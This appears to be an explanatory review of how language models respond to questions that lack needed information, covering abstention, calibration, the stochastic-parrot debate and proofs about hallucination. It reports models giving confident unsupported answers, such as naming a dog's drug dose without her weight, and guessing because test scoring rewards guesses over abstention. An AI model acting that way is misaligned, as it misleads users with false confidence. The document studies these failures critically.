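# How reliable are language models' judgements when information is missing?

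## What it means to judge on too little information

Large language models are programs that learn to write text from enormous collections of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them, and people ask these chatbots for diagnoses, legal opinions, school grades and everyday advice. The request often leaves out something that the answer depends on, and the model often gives a definite answer anyway. Researchers disagree about how much of this tendency comes from the models' design, how much from their training, and how much from the fact that nobody could answer well with so little information.

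*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog with a prescription for prednisone, a steroid, at 5 mg per kilogram of body weight. Her owner asks how much to give her but doesn't mention her weight. The dose would be 50 mg for a 10 kg dog and 150 mg for a 30 kg dog. (The rate is only for the arithmetic here, not for dosing a dog.) A model that answers "50 mg" has assumed that the dog weighs 10 kg, and if she weighs 30 kg, she gets a third of the prescribed dose.

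Such a reply is an unsupported commitment, meaning a definite answer that the available information does not justify. It can still be right. If the dog happens to weigh 10 kg, 50 mg is the correct dose, but the owner cannot tell whether the model knew that or guessed. Researchers call a confident, plausible statement that is false a hallucination. Counting only hallucinations therefore underestimates how often models make unsupported commitments, because it leaves out the lucky guesses.

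A good reply is easy to write. It tells the owner to multiply the dog's weight in kilograms by 5, perhaps works through the 10 kg case, and asks what the dog weighs. This is a form of abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer. Besides "I don't know", Kirichenko and colleagues count as abstention any reply that answers only part of a question or asks for the missing detail.

### A definition, and where it is too strict

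*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the idea formally. A question $q$ comes with a context $c$, which is everything else the model receives, including the prompt, any documents, the earlier conversation and search results. Let $F(c,q)$ be the set of answers that the context supports. If the set contains exactly one answer, $|F(c,q)| = 1$, the question is answerable and the model should give that answer. Otherwise, the question is under-specified and the model should abstain.

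Suppose the dog could weigh anything from 2 to 60 kg. Then $F$ contains every dose from 10 to 300 mg. If we add the sentence "she weighs 10 kg" to the context, $F$ contains only 50 mg. $F$ is empty if one line of the vet's notes gives her weight as 10 kg and another gives it as 30 kg, because no dose agrees with both.

This works well for mathematics problems, where a researcher can delete one number and be sure that the problem now has many possible answers instead of one. For ordinary advice it is too strict, partly because it counts the possible answers without considering how likely each one is. Suppose a patient's symptoms point to a common infection in 99 cases out of 100 and to something rare in the other. $F$ has two members, just as it would if the odds were even, yet most doctors would name the infection and say what to watch for. Whether to answer depends on a confidence threshold,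 which is the probability of being right above which answering is better than abstaining. That threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Everyday questions are also often less specific than the definition requires. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) give the example of a user asking when the first Harry Potter film came out, which depends on the country. They cite other researchers' finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, are ambiguous in this way. A search assistant that abstained on all such questions would leave more than half unanswered and be of little use.

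Abstention is better understood as a matter of degree. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) model it as a number between 0 (a full answer) and 1 (a full refusal), with hedged and partial answers in between. Choosing the right point on that scale is the hard part. Kirchhof and colleagues describe three ways to get it wrong: asking so many questions that the user gives up, writing a very long answer that covers every case, and silently filling the gap with an assumption. Only the last hides the problem from the user. The reply "for a 10 kg dog, 50 mg" also assumes a weight, but it includes that weight, so the owner can correct it.

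### What can be missing

In the dog's case, the missing fact belongs in the context. The owner could supply it in four words, and without it, memorising every veterinary textbook would not help a model work out the dose.

A fact missing from the model's training is a different matter. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, for the birthday of the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Nothing is unclear about that question. It has exactly one correct answer, which the model had not learned, and more training data or a web search could supply it. The same remedy works for facts that have changed since training ended. (Here the formal definition needs some care: if $c$ means only the supplied text, then almost every trivia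 question is under-specified, so $F$ has to allow for common knowledge of the world.)

Sometimes the request itself is unclear. A user pastes in a cover letter and writes "make this better", which might mean shorter, warmer or more formal. Kirchhof and colleagues write the resulting uncertainty as an average over the tasks $t$ that the user may have in mind,

$$P(y \mid x) = \int P(y \mid t)\,P(t \mid x)\,dt,$$

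where $x$ is the conversation so far and $y$ is what the model writes next. A model can be very good at each task and still spread its probability over replies to several of them.

A question with a false premise calls for correction rather than more detail. If asked whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, a model should reply that leopards have no wings. Under Kirichenko and colleagues' scoring instructions, a reply that simply praises the leopard's speed counts as a failure. Other questions, such as those about unsolved problems or future events, have no known answer, and more context doesn't make them answerable. Questions of taste are similar, since the answer depends on who is asking.

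It can be hard to tell whether a model answered wrongly because it didn't know a fact or because the question left out context. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. The models may not have known the answer, or they may have needed to know which field the abbreviation came from. Either "I don't know" or "Where did you see it?" would have been a good reply.

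*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes all these failures as the model answering a different question from the one the user asked. For example, "50 mg" would be a good answer if the user had asked about a 10 kg dog. This description fits the dog and leopard examples better than the birthday example, where the question is clear and only the fact is missing.

### Uncertainty that more information would remove

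Statisticians have an older division between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more information, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or noise in the thing itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, where no further data or context will improve on a forecast of 50% heads.

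The dog's unknown weight is hard to classify as either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, classify under-specified context as aleatoric, because further training would not tell the model what this dog weighs, and they recommend abstention. Kirchhof and colleagues object that a chatbot can ask for the weight. The uncertainty is irreducible given only the original message, but it disappears if the owner weighs the dog and replies. They conclude that, for a conversational system, the label is largely a choice about which uncertainties to keep trying to reduce.

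The objection seems right. In practice, how a system should handle a missing fact depends on where the fact can be found. The system should search if the fact is on the web and ask if only the user knows it. If nobody knows it, the system should give the odds or say that it is unknown.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps:

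$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

When asked for a dose that depends on a patient's missing weight, a language model gives some probability to both "50 mg" and "How much does she weigh?" The procedure that generates the reply doesn't require a number, nor does it include a check that the weight was given. Which reply the model gives depends on how training changed the probabilities.

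The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) outlines two main stages of training. In the first, pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and for text the model learns to predict the next token. The resulting base model continues a text much as its sources might have done. It retains facts that recur in those sources. Kalai and colleagues (2026) note that models rarely get a country's capital wrong but have to guess a birthday that appears in the training data once or never.

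Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers and reward it for replies that people prefer. In mathematics and programming, they also reward it when an automatic checker confirms its result. Gu and colleagues point out that this last kind of training often assumes that a valid solution exists, so it may teach the model little about what to do when there is none.

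Many recent systems are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before the final answer. The safety report gives the example of two models answering a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. The model without written reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube" and then gives reasons for it. The reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on an answer. Comparing possible answers in this way sometimes exposes a missing fact, but Gu and colleagues found that models may write down that something is missing and then answer anyway.

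### Confidence and calibration

To abstain at the right moments, a system needs to estimate how likely it is to be right. Calibration is how closely such estimates match how often the system is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, a model is well calibrated if, for every value of $p$, a fraction $p$ of the answers it gives with confidence $p$ are correct.

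Calibration differs from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the case of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Calibration also doesn't make a model abstain. If one dog in twenty-five weighs about 10 kg, a calibrated confidence in "50 mg" is about 4%. That is an excellent reason not to name that dose, but a further step has to use the figure to decide whether to answer.

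A model's confidence may appear in its token probabilities, in a statement such as "I am 80% sure", or in behaviour such as hedging. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Users normally see only the text, not the token probabilities.

Post-training tends to make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, a 2023 model, which show that its confidence on multiple-choice questions tracked accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. *SupportCal* (2026) reports that base models were also generally better calibrated than the assistants made from them on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. These tests include the correct answer among the options, so they are more relevant to gaps in a model's knowledge than to facts left out of a question. Developers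 publish little further evidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures.

### Four candidate explanations

The model's uncertainty may come from the missing information, since a vet could not name the dose from the owner's message either. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that developers cannot train this kind of uncertainty away, because it arises when the user writes the message. They are right, but this explains only why the model cannot be sure of the right dose, not why it names one when a vet would ask for more information. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucination is avoidable, because models can abstain.

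Another possible cause of unsupported commitment is the model's machinery, either the transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) or the practice of producing text one predicted token at a time. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits, together with flawed data, guarantee some baseline of hallucination, which bad incentives then amplify. Kalai and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, instead derive errors from fitting a model to the distribution of language. Their analysis does not depend on transformers or next-word prediction, though they allow that a particular architecture can add errors of its own. If the machinery is the cause, unsupported commitment should persist when only training and scoring change.

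Models may instead have learned this habit from training and grading. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so it scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Developers choose between models partly on such scores. The human raters whose preferences shape post-training may also reinforce the habit, since they often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. If this explanation is right, models should abstain more when training and grading reward it.

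The harm may instead come from how people use the models. Gu and colleagues note that users' medical questions often omit key symptoms, test results or current drugs but still ask for a concrete recommendation. Users then take a confident tone as a sign of reliability. If this is the main source of harm, the same model should do well when given a complete case description and badly in conversation with the patient.

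More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and a count of wrong answers alone is consistent with all of them. To tell them apart, an experiment has to withhold the same fact throughout and change something else, such as the network, the reward or the person asking.

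## The 2021 argument that language models have no access to meaning

If a model names a dose without being told the dog's weight, one possible reason is that it doesn't understand what a dog or a dose is. The best-known argument for this view predates ChatGPT. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". The paper called such a system a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance), and critics of AI have used the phrase ever since.

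Most of the paper is about other things, such as the energy that training consumes and the prejudices in text collected from the web. The argument about meaning takes up only a few paragraphs. Laid out in full, it has six steps:

1. People interpret language by working out what the speaker or writer means. They rely on common ground (what both sides know, and know that they share) and on guesses about the other person's beliefs and intentions. They do this even with writers they have never met.
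2. Developers train a language model to predict strings of text. The training data contain only the form of language, such as the marks on a page.
3. Nothing can learn meaning from form alone.
4. So no communicative intent, model of the world or model of the reader's state of mind lies behind the text that a language model produces.
5. Any coherence that a reader finds in the text therefore comes from the reader.
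6. Readers supply it without noticing and assume that somebody answers for the words, so fluent text is liable to win trust that it has not earned.

The claims about people (1 and 6) could be true even if the claims about models (2 to 4) were false.

The paper's example is a passage by GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. Two other researchers, McGuffie and Newhouse, had prompted it about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary group. The resulting questions and answers include a long biography of the group's leader, Dmitry Utkin. The biography gives his year of birth, lists the battalions he commanded, and describes him as a member of parliament since 2016 who has also led military units in Ukraine since 2014. It cites "open sources" for his current whereabouts.

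Bender and colleagues use the passage to show how easily text can seem coherent, and they do not check any of these details. A reader who reads "according to open sources" pictures a writer who consulted some, but GPT-3 was predicting what tends to come next in text of that kind.

### The octopus

The claim that form alone cannot teach meaning comes from an earlier paper. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the letters stand for "natural language understanding"), define meaning as a relation

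$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

where $E$ is the set of expressions in a language and $I$ is the set of communicative intents, meaning whatever people use those expressions to achieve. To understand an expression $e$ is to recover the intent $i$ behind it. When the dog's owner asks how much to give her, the intent concerns one particular animal with a particular weight, whether or not the message mentions it.

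A story illustrates the argument. Two English speakers, A and B, are stuck on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

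This works for small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that after similarly worded messages. A finds the reply meaningful, but only because of how she interprets it. Later a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot help. Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

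Bender and Koller argue that more text would not help, and offer two narrower cases. In the first, developers train a model on all the correctly written Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never show it what any program does when it runs. Bender and Koller see no way for the model to work out a program's output. In the second, developers train the model on English text and, separately, on photographs without captions. Nothing in the training would connect the word "dog" to any region of a picture.

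In *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting* (2023), a lecture at a children's hospital in Toronto, Bender asked the audience to imagine themselves in the octopus's position. They are alone in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time, but someone has removed every document that contains pictures or any language other than Thai. She asked whether they could learn Thai. Anyone who tried to do it by finding the translation of a book they already knew well would be using information from outside the text.

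### What follows for missing information

Bender and colleagues held that a language model has no model of the world or of its reader. Applying that view to incomplete questions is an inference, because they did not study such questions. They ran no experiments in which they removed information, and they did not consider whether a model might decline to answer. They also did not claim that most of what a model writes is false.

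To recognise that the prednisone question is incomplete, a system has to represent a fact about the world, that the dose depends on the dog's weight, and a fact about the conversation, that the owner has not given the weight. A system that represented neither could not tell that anything was missing and would continue with whatever text usually comes next.

Sometimes that text is a question. Vets must often have written "how much does she weigh?" after a request like this one, and a system that had learned only which phrases tend to follow others could copy them. So a sensible reply to a familiar question proves little. The inference is easier to test in cases where the familiar wording doesn't match the facts needed.

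Bender and Koller cite two experiments of this kind on BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance when Niven and Kao added items that negated one piece of each original, so that particular words no longer gave away the answer. BERT scored well below chance on a test by McCoy and colleagues of whether one sentence follows from another, in which shortcuts such as counting shared words lead to the wrong answer.

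If the inference holds for missing information, a model would be just as ready to name a dose if the dog's weight were replaced with her age, which is no use for working out the dose. Researchers who matched the wording of answerable and under-specified questions would find nothing in the model's internal activity that separates the two. Rewarding abstention would make the model abstain more on every kind of question, including those that supply all the facts, because it could not tell them apart. If a model instead detects that information is missing and answers anyway, there must be another cause, perhaps how developers train or grade it.

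Failing these tests would not prove that a model lacks meaning, since people who understand a question perfectly well sometimes guess too.

### What has changed since 2021

Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems that learn from predicting strings, and they accept that other data could teach some meaning. Their examples resemble data now commonly used to train models. They concede that the Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input, and that a model equipped to interpret these could conceivably learn what Java means. The automatic checks in post-training play a similar role. Bender and Koller also mention photographs, and dialogues labelled by whether the communication succeeded. Many current models accept images, and the human ratings used in post-training are a crude label of communicative success.

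The claim that training data contain only form is therefore true of pretraining on text but not of the chatbots people use. It is less clear how much this difference helps when information is missing. A rater who compares two replies about prednisone may never find out what the dog weighed or whether the owner came to harm. The ratings show only which replies people prefer, and raters may prefer a specific dose such as "50 mg". Tools help more directly, because a chatbot can find the dog's weight in her medical record, but only if something prompts it to look.

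*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that the parrot metaphor no longer fits reasoning models, because they gain information from their own utterances. If a model writes "the weight is not given", those words become part of the text from which it predicts the rest. But Gu and colleagues found that models may answer anyway after noting that information is missing.

### Four disputes under one name

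People who call a model a stochastic parrot may mean that it only reproduces surface patterns, that its words don't refer to anything, that it has no intentions, or that nobody is responsible for what it writes. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested the claim about surface patterns with invented languages. One task used three prompts, each asking for a story of about 20 sentences. The first asked for an ordinary English story. The second also asked for an ordinary story, but listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. The third described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. A model that merely echoes its prompt should use the rare pairs about equally often in response to the second and third prompts. However,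 GPT-4o's use of them depended on what the prompt told it to do with them. They made up a median of 0% of all letter pairs in stories from the first prompt, 0.2% from the second and 57% from the third.

The result was much weaker for Llama, the only base model of the five they tested. It hardly used the rare pairs, and its stories in the new language were not reliably different from those it wrote after only seeing the list. Llama did follow rules to some extent in another task, which required an extra, irrelevant verb. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that surface statistics cannot explain even base models, though they do not claim to have found human-like understanding. Their best evidence comes from models less like those the 2021 paper described. It also concerns following instructions in the prompt, which is a different skill from noticing what a prompt leaves out.

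The dispute about reference is harder to settle by experiment. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that text carries information about the world because the people who wrote it interacted with the world, much as smoke carries information about fire. For a system's words to refer, they say, the system must also use that information, and its internal states must have the function of carrying it, so that they can be wrong. Søgaard, in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), reads them as granting reference only to chatbots that have learned from human feedback, and objects that this leads to an absurd result. If feedback training left a model unchanged because it was already optimal, the copies before and after training would be identical, yet only the trained copy's words would refer to anything.

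Søgaard's own case rests partly on translation. The relations that models learn among words in one language resemble those in another so closely that researchers can extract bilingual dictionaries without giving the models any translations. He argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only how words relate to other words. Bender and Koller had anticipated such results and argued that if a system trained only on form came to translate accurately, that would show that accurate translation does not require understanding. The two sides differ over what understanding is, so agreeing on every experimental result here would not settle their dispute.

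Images pose a more specific problem for the octopus argument. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), researchers can map language models' representations of words onto vision models' representations precisely enough to retrieve a visual concept from text alone. This is close to the case of the uncaptioned photographs, which Bender and Koller treated as impossible. They could reply that any captioned examples used to fit the map connect the words to the images, but that reply would not apply to mappings made without captioned examples.

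The dispute about reference may not matter for the dog's dose. *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* (2025) reports an argument by Piantadosi and Hill that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. "Postage stamp", for example, gets its meaning largely from "payment", "letter" and "delivery". A dose in milligrams per kilogram requires a weight, which is also a relation between concepts, and a system could learn it from text without seeing a dog.

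### Can text teach anything about intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, base their version of the sceptical view on intention rather than reference. They argue that words have literal meaning only if whatever produces them has certain kinds of intention, and that language models cannot plausibly have these.

A model could still learn about other people's intentions, because people with intentions wrote its training data. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with a toy encyclopaedia. One group of imaginary authors believed one set of statements, a second group believed a different set, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 short articles without labels showing which type of author wrote each one. Partway through an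 article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first group, 89% of the articles the network produced fitted that group's beliefs.

He also describes an earlier experiment on real text. Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit inside the model came to predict with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and forcing that unit's value up or down changed the tone of the reviews the model wrote.

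These results count against the claim that models learn nothing from text about the minds of the people who wrote it. Andreas accepts that the toy network as a whole has no communicative intent, since its articles contradict one another. More importantly for missing information, both experiments concern the author of a text, while the dog's owner needs a system that keeps track of what its reader has and has not said. Modelling authors could even make a system more likely to answer without enough information. If a question looks like a textbook exercise, the next line would most likely come from someone who has the missing figure.

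Researchers still disagree about this argument. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) calls the parrot label an insult to people's intelligence. He also quotes Bender and Hanna's 2025 restatement of it, which still denies that models have any understanding or communicative intent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided". The evidence since 2021 makes it hard to maintain that models only shuffle surface patterns. Whether to call what they do "understanding" depends largely on definitions, and answering that question would not show whether a model can notice a missing weight.

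### Why readers may be misled either way

Suppose a model understands dosing, detects that the weight is missing and still answers "50 mg" because its training favoured definite answers. The owner is no better off than if the model had understood nothing. So the claim about readers' misplaced trust holds even if the claim about understanding is wrong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the parrot metaphor as a warning against inferring understanding from fluency, while allowing that some AI systems may be capable of a form of understanding.

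People attributed understanding to computers long before GPT-3. Bender and Koller note that users became attached to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Bender and colleagues add that the fluency of a machine translation affects how adequate people judge it to be. Neither paper measures how much people trust a chatbot's answer to an incomplete question, which would require experiments with users.

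The design of chatbots may add to the problem. In *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (2024), Bender points out that developers used to build chatbots for a fixed range of requests, so users had a fairly clear idea of what the system could do. A language model can reply to any input with engaging text on the right topic, so a reply no longer shows users that the system was built for their question.

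Bender's remedy is to restrict where people use synthetic text. By the criteria in the 2023 lecture, a use is acceptable only if the content doesn't matter or someone can check it thoroughly and efficiently, and only if the fluency would not mislead anyone. Bias, plagiarism and privacy must also be under control, and a person or organisation must be accountable for the content. (The 2021 paper had already proposed accountability for the truth of what a system says as a way to tell communicative intent from mere control over a model's style or topic.) Bender then rated possible medical uses by whether the user could check the output:

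| Use | User | Can check accuracy? | Can reduce bias? | Has time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing discharge summaries | clinician | yes | yes | uncertain |
| Describing test results | clinician | yes | yes | no |
| Summarising a patient's visit | clinician | uncertain | uncertain | no |
| Help with diagnosis | clinician | no | no | not rated |
| Answering medical questions | patient | no | no | not rated |
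| Searching a vetted database | patient | yes | yes | not rated |

These ratings are one critic's judgements from 2023, and some are debatable. A clinician can often test a suggested diagnosis, for example by ordering a scan. But the difference between clinicians and patients matters when a question is incomplete. A doctor can check a draft discharge summary against the patient's chart and see what is missing. A patient who leaves out a symptom usually does so because it didn't seem important, and a fluent answer gives them no reason to reconsider.

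## What mathematical proofs say about unavoidable error

Suppose the owner's message leaves 25 equally likely weights for her dog, each requiring a different dose. A system that names a dose will be right one time in 25 on average. Neither a larger model nor a vet can do better, because nothing in the message favours the right dose over the other 24.

The same holds for any question whose context $c$ leaves $k$ equally likely answers. Let $q(a)$ be the probability that a system gives answer $a$. The system sees only $c$, so its choice cannot depend on which answer is true, and

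$$P(\text{right}) = \sum_{a} \frac{1}{k}\, q(a) \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

The probabilities $q(a)$ add up to 1 if the system always answers and to less if it sometimes abstains. A system that answers with probability $s$ is right with probability $s/k$ and wrong with probability $s(1 - 1/k)$. Its designers can change $s$, but the share of its answers that are right is always $1/k$.

When some answers are more likely than others, accuracy can be no higher than the probability of the most likely one, such as 99% for the patient whose symptoms nearly always mean a common infection. A model can exceed the limit by asking for the dog's weight, because the owner's reply changes $c$.

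A system could still avoid every error by setting $s$ to zero. Researchers have therefore tried to prove the stronger claim that pretraining, or computation itself, forces language models to make errors.

### Errors from pretraining

Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining can lead a model to write falsehoods even if every training text is true. (The proof appeared in the 2025 preprint and, in revised form, in *Nature* in 2026.) The result isn't obvious, because a model could avoid falsehoods by always writing "I don't know" or by reciting training texts at random. But a model that did either would do badly in pretraining, which rewards giving high probability to new text of the same kind.

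The proof uses these quantities:

- $V$ is the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible but wrong ones. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of texts in them.
- $p$ is the distribution of the training text. All of it is valid, so $p(E) = 0$.
- $\hat p$ is the model's own distribution, and $\text{err} = \hat p(E)$ is the probability that a text it writes is wrong.

Kalai and colleagues then set the model a different task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the test texts come from $p$, and the other half are errors picked at random from $E$. A simple program labels each text $x$ by looking up the model's probability for it. If $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$, the program labels the text valid, and otherwise it labels it an error. The threshold is the probability of getting one particular error by picking from $E$ at random. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of labels that are wrong. Then

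$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The last term is $\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$, where $T$ is the set of texts that the program accepts as valid. It is the difference between how often the model writes such texts and how often they occur in the training distribution, so it is a weak measure of miscalibration.

The program can go wrong by accepting an error. Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model writes each accepted error with probability above $1/|E|$. Accepted errors are therefore more than twice as common in the model's output as in the test.

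The program can also reject a valid text. Suppose rejected valid texts make up a share $r$ of the test. Valid texts fill only half of the test, so the rejected ones make up $2r$ of the training distribution. The share of rejected texts in the model's output is within $\delta$ of their share in training. The model writes each rejected text with probability at most $1/|E|$, so the valid ones account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of its output. The other rejected texts it writes must be errors, and they make up at least $2r - |V|/|E| - \delta$ of its output. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

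In the version with prompts, $V_c$ and $E_c$ are the valid and wrong replies to a prompt $c$, and the ratio becomes the largest $|V_c|$ divided by the smallest $|E_c|$. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong replies and two valid ones, the correct date and "I don't know". If the program mislabels 40% of the test and $\delta$ is 0.02, then

$$\text{err} \ge 2(0.4) - \frac{2}{364} - 0.02 \approx 0.77.$$

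A model whose probabilities separate true birthdays from false ones only slightly better than a coin toss will give a false date at least 77% of the time. With a mislabelling rate of 1%, the lower bound on the error rate falls below zero, so it no longer implies that the model must make errors. This difference explains why pretrained models can spell well and still make up birthdays.

Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small because it minimises a loss, the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over the training distribution. If a model generated accepted texts too often or too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by a suitable common factor (and rescaling the total to 1) would reduce that loss. The slope of the loss in the direction of this adjustment has magnitude $\delta$, so $\delta$ is zero in a model that no such adjustment can improve.

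A model that always says "I don't know" can avoid errors despite the bound because its $\delta$ is large. Suppose the training texts answer birthday questions with a date 90% of the time and with "I don't know" 10% of the time. The program accepts only "I don't know", which the model writes every time, so $\delta$ is 0.9. The mislabelling rate is 0.45, and the bound drops to just below zero. The model avoids errors by abstaining far more often than its training texts do.

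### Facts that appear once

For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues can replace the mislabelling rate with something that developers could count. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, and let $\text{sr}$, the singleton rate, be the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by $N$. With probability at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

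With a billion examples, the third term is about 0.005. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a calibrated pretrained model should give false dates for at least roughly 20% of birthdays.

Facts that a model has seen only once in training predict its errors about facts it has never seen. If we set aside one training example at random, the remaining examples lack its fact only if that fact appears once in the whole collection. The share of training examples whose fact appears only once therefore estimates how often the next text will contain a new fact. Alan Turing devised this method.

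For the new facts, the proof uses the same reasoning as the $1/k$ limit. Kalai and colleagues explain in the supplement to the *Nature* article that training gives the model no information about an unseen birthday, so the true date can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training ends. They also describe a model that nearly matches the bound. It memorises every birthday it has seen, and for the others it abstains as often as the training texts do and otherwise picks a date at random. This model is calibrated, and its error rate is close to the singleton rate.

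*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024; first posted in 2023) proves an earlier form of the result that doesn't include prompts or abstention. Its example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

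Kalai and Vempala's result does not explain every made-up answer. Models have been notorious for making up references, but the bound gives no reason for them to do so, because books and articles usually appear many times in training data, in catalogues, reference lists and their authors' web pages. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since a model has to store many other things besides titles.

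### What the bound leaves open

The preprint's argument doesn't depend on transformers or next-word prediction, because any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of probabilities for the next word. Producing text one word at a time therefore doesn't restrict what a model can express. Kalai and colleagues note that people also speak one word at a time. The *Nature* version puts more blame on "next-word pretraining", but the mathematics is the same.

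Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, made some errors because of their design. They chose each word using only the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", or the same sentence beginning with "He", such a model has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". The first word of the sentence shows which is right, but the model can use only "out of". If both sentences are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong. Transformers can use much more of the preceding text, so this proof does not apply to them.

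The bound also applies only to calibrated models, which in practice are those fresh from pretraining. Under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", the preprint gives the counterexample of a system that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. Post-training can move a model towards this behaviour by making abstentions more frequent than they are in its training texts. Kalai and colleagues conclude in *Nature* that hallucination comes from training objectives and from grading that rewards guessing, "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency".

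The bound may not cover a fact missing from the user's message. In the version with prompts, the dog owner's message would be $c$, but "50 mg" can be right for one owner and wrong for another who sends the same words, so it belongs in neither $V_c$ nor $E_c$. The preprint gives a similar example, in which a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Its definition of an error doesn't cover such cases because it depends only on the prompt and the reply. Kalai and colleagues suggest extending the theory to this "hidden context".

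One could avoid this problem by counting every definite dose as an error, since the message justifies none of them. Only replies such as "how much does she weigh?" would then be valid. The theorem would still apply, but it would no longer show that many errors are unavoidable. Whether a message states a weight is a regular pattern, more like spelling than like birthdays, so a good model could learn to recognise it and bring $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ close to zero. Kalai and Vempala make a similar point about summaries and translations. They see no clear statistical reason why a model must misreport a text it has been given, because a system that can check its output against the source could discard the mistakes.

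Pretraining could still encourage models to give unsupported answers in a way that these theorems do not cover. To take an invented figure, suppose that 70% of the training replies to questions like the owner's name a dose, because the vets who wrote them had the dog's chart. A calibrated model would learn to name a dose about 70% of the time too, but without the chart that justified the vets' answers. With 25 equally likely doses, it would be wrong in $0.7 \times 24/25$, or about 67%, of cases, even if every vet's reply was correct.

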